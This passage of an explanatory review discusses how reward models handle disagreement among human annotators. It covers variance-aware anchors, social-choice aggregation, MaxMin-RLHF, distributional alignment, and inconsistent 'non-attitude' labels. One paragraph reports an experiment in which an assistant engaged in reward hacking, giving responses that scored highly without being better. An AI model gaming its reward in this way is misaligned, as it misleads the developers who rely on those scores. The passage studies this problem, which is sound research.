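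Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, instead use two anchors, a low and a high threshold of quality. The probability that a person would place a response above a threshold τ is

P(above τ) = Φ((μ − τ) / σ)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the response's reward, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. One threshold gives one equation, which many combinations of μ and σ satisfy. Two thresholds give two equations with a single solution. With thresholds at −1 and 1, for example:

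| Above the low threshold | Above the high threshold | μ | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84% | 16% | 0 | 1 |
| 98% | 2% | 0 | 0.5 |
| 98% | 50% | 1 | 1 |

The responses in the first two rows have the same mean and would split a vote 50–50, but people disagree more about the first.

The proof assumes that the anchor labels and the preferences come from the same range of opinions, but in the experiments they did not. An existing reward model or a language model scored each response, and the team sorted the scores into a bottom quarter, a middle half and a top quarter. A single grade from a single judge contains no information about how much people disagree, so the spread a model learns from such grades may partly measure how hard the judge is to predict.

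The soft labels on the preference pairs were the only source of human disagreement. But the team discarded every pair with an evenly split vote, and in one of its four datasets, the votes came from ten reward models instead of people.

The table gives the accuracy of reward models with 8 billion parameters on two benchmarks, RewardBench and PPE-P, after training on MultiPref or HelpSteer2.

| Reward model | MultiPref, RewardBench | MultiPref, PPE-P | HelpSteer2, RewardBench | HelpSteer2, PPE-P |
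|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 69.0% | 59.9% | 85.1% | 60.0% |
| Bradley-Terry, soft labels | 72.6% | 60.4% | 87.1% | 60.4% |
| Mean and variance, no anchors | 78.3% | 60.9% | 88.2% | 60.4% |
| Anchors from Skywork | 82.9% | 61.3% | 88.0% | 61.5% |
| Anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 60.5% | 88.8% | 61.8% |
| Anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 83.1% | 61.0% | 87.6% | 61.3% |

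Anchors helped a good deal on RewardBench after training on MultiPref, but the other differences are small. Soft labels beat majority labels in all four columns, but majority labels did better on RewardBench with smaller models trained on MultiPref.

Part of the gain from anchors may come from the quality of the judge. The Skywork reward model, from the project that cleaned millions of preference pairs, scores 93.1% on RewardBench by itself, so its grades add information that the other models in the table never received. Copying a stronger judge can't explain the whole gain, because DeepSeek-V4-Flash scores only 81.7%, slightly less than the MultiPref model it anchored. A fairer test would give the same grades to an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, but Fang and colleagues did not include that comparison.

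They did train a 1-billion-parameter assistant, using 3-billion-parameter reward models trained on MultiPref. A separate 13-billion-parameter reward model then scored the assistant's responses to 500 new prompts. The scores stayed high throughout training with the anchored reward models, but soon fell with those that used majority labels or a variance without anchors. The team attributes the fall to reward hacking, in which the assistant learns to give responses that the reward model scores highly but that are no better. It reports no such rapid fall for the Bradley-Terry model trained on soft labels, so keeping the disagreement in the labels may have helped even without a variance. But because a single reward model scored the responses, the experiment doesn't show that the assistant satisfied a wider range of people.

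Fang and colleagues also used reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses to a prompt. Ranking the responses by a low percentile of the predicted rewards worked better than ranking them by a higher one. Suppose one response has a mean predicted reward of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1, and another has a mean of 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.25. The first has the higher mean but the lower 10th percentile, at −0.78 compared with −0.02. If the predicted spread measured disagreement among people, a developer could rank by a low percentile to find responses that few people dislike.

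### Choosing a response when groups disagree

A developer can keep all the labels and still train an assistant with one behavior. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys research that treats reward modeling as a kind of election. Under ideal conditions, a Bradley-Terry model trained on everyone's labels ranks responses by their Borda score, which is how often people prefer a response to a randomly chosen alternative. If the developer first takes a majority vote on each pair, the model instead ranks responses by how many of these votes they win.

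The two rules can favor different responses. Suppose the headache example has a third response, C, which only tells the user to see a doctor. 60% of annotators rank A (the direct answer) first, then B (the answer with added advice), then C. The other 40% rank B first, then C, then A.

| | Wins majority votes against | Average share of annotators who prefer it |
|---|---|---|
| A | B and C | 60% |
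| B | C | 70% |
| C | Nothing | 20% |

A wins if the data keeps only majority labels, but B wins if it keeps all the labels, because everyone ranks B first or second. Keeping disagreement in the data can therefore teach the assistant a different single behavior, in this case the compromise, B.

But Borda scores depend on which responses are compared. Without C, A would beat B by 60% to 40%. Real reward models also cannot score each response independently, because they use the same parameters for all of them. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that simple models of this kind can rank a response below one that every annotator considers worse.

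Halpern, Micha, Ariel Procaccia and Itai Shapira proposed in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* that developers train several reward models instead of one, so that the share of models that score one response above another matches the share of annotators who prefer it. On the headache question, three out of five models would score A above B. This preserves the split on each pair of responses, but not necessarily how annotators' preferences on one pair relate to their preferences on another. If 60% of annotators prefer the direct answer about headaches and 60% prefer the direct answer about back pain, the share who prefer both could be anywhere from 20% to 60%. The set of models could match both splits and still represent combinations of views that few annotators hold.

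MaxMin-RLHF, a method proposed by Chakraborty and colleagues in 2024, starts from groups of people with different preferences. It trains one assistant to do as well as possible for the group it serves worst. Suppose the two groups in the headache example have these rewards:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority group (60%) | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Minority group (40%) | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Weighted average | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
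| Lower of the two groups | 0 | 2 | 0 |

An assistant that maximizes the average reward gives A, and one that maximizes the lower of the two groups' rewards gives B. But preference pairs determine only the differences between rewards within a group. Adding 3 to all of the minority's rewards would fit its choices equally well. The lower rewards would then be 3 for A and 2 for B, so the second assistant would also give A. A developer therefore has to decide how to compare rewards across groups, since this can't be determined from the labels.

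A method that protects minorities also requires information about how strongly people feel, which a single comparison per annotator can't provide. Halpern and colleagues explain that under certain assumptions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to work out the mix of preferences. Researchers can use the second comparison only if the dataset records which labels came from the same person.

An assistant could also vary its answers in the same proportions as people do. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a 1-billion-parameter model on the distribution of answers to opinion surveys. On new questions, the average Wasserstein distance between the model's answers and people's was 0.13, compared with 0.22 before training. A version trained on answers from a quiz show lost some of its creative ability, and Jo calls such side effects unpredictable.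 An assistant that answered medical questions this way would give different advice to people with the same complaint, which supporters of consistent behavior want to avoid.

### Answers without a preference

All of these methods assume that a label expresses a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many labels don't. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people's answers to the same survey question bore little relation to each other over time. Researchers came to call such answers "non-attitudes", because people may answer a question out of politeness without having an opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish non-attitudes from genuine preferences, from preferences that people construct on the spot, and from artifacts such as a misread task. They propose four checks on whether an annotator is consistent:

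- Repeat the same item later.
- Reword an item without changing its meaning.
- Change the order in which the responses appear.
- Ask about different items that involve the same value.

Ghafouri and colleagues applied the first two checks to existing data. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses on a 100-point scale, they found 683 cases in which someone had rated two nearly identical items. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 136 of these cases (20%). They also report that the typical annotator was inconsistent on 56% of such pairs, which is hard to reconcile with 20% overall unless the more consistent annotators had rated far more pairs.

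One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. The researchers examined 44 inconsistent ratings of identical items and classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. These proportions apply only to ratings already found to be inconsistent. The researchers also based the classification partly on the item's content. They counted inconsistent ratings of greetings as non-attitudes because a greeting gives people little to have a preference about, so the finding that all inconsistencies on generic content were non-attitudes is close to true by definition.

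A test of the effect of wording used PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful a request is from 0 to 100. For three pairs of requests with the same meaning, the same annotator's two ratings differed by more than 15 points 29% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

More consistent annotators rated requests as 13 points more harmful on average. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign that inconsistency biases the labels toward permissiveness. Another possible explanation is that someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has less room to be inconsistent than someone who uses the middle of the scale. If so, filtering by consistency could remove people with moderate views instead of people with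 no views. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether filtering improves reward models.

Their objection is a serious problem for perspectivists who treat every split as a difference in viewpoint. If 40 of 100 annotators chose B only because they had no preference and had to pick something, a soft label would make the pair look contested. A calibrated ensemble of five would include two reward models for a view that few people hold. Repeating a small share of the items, or letting annotators say they have no preference, would reveal some of these cases. But not everyone who wavers should be discarded. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a person who chooses A in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference worth learning from.

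The argument for convergent labels depends less on annotators having preferences of their own, because they can apply a written policy without them. But their agreement is then no evidence that people want what the policy requires. Wording can also affect how people apply a rule. If the annotator who gave the reactor requests 100 and 0 had been enforcing a ban on dangerous instructions, they would probably have missed one of the two.

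None of the four checks can detect annotators who interpret a question differently from one another but answer consistently. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, each may repeat their own answers every time. A developer would have to ask them why they chose those answers to discover the difference.
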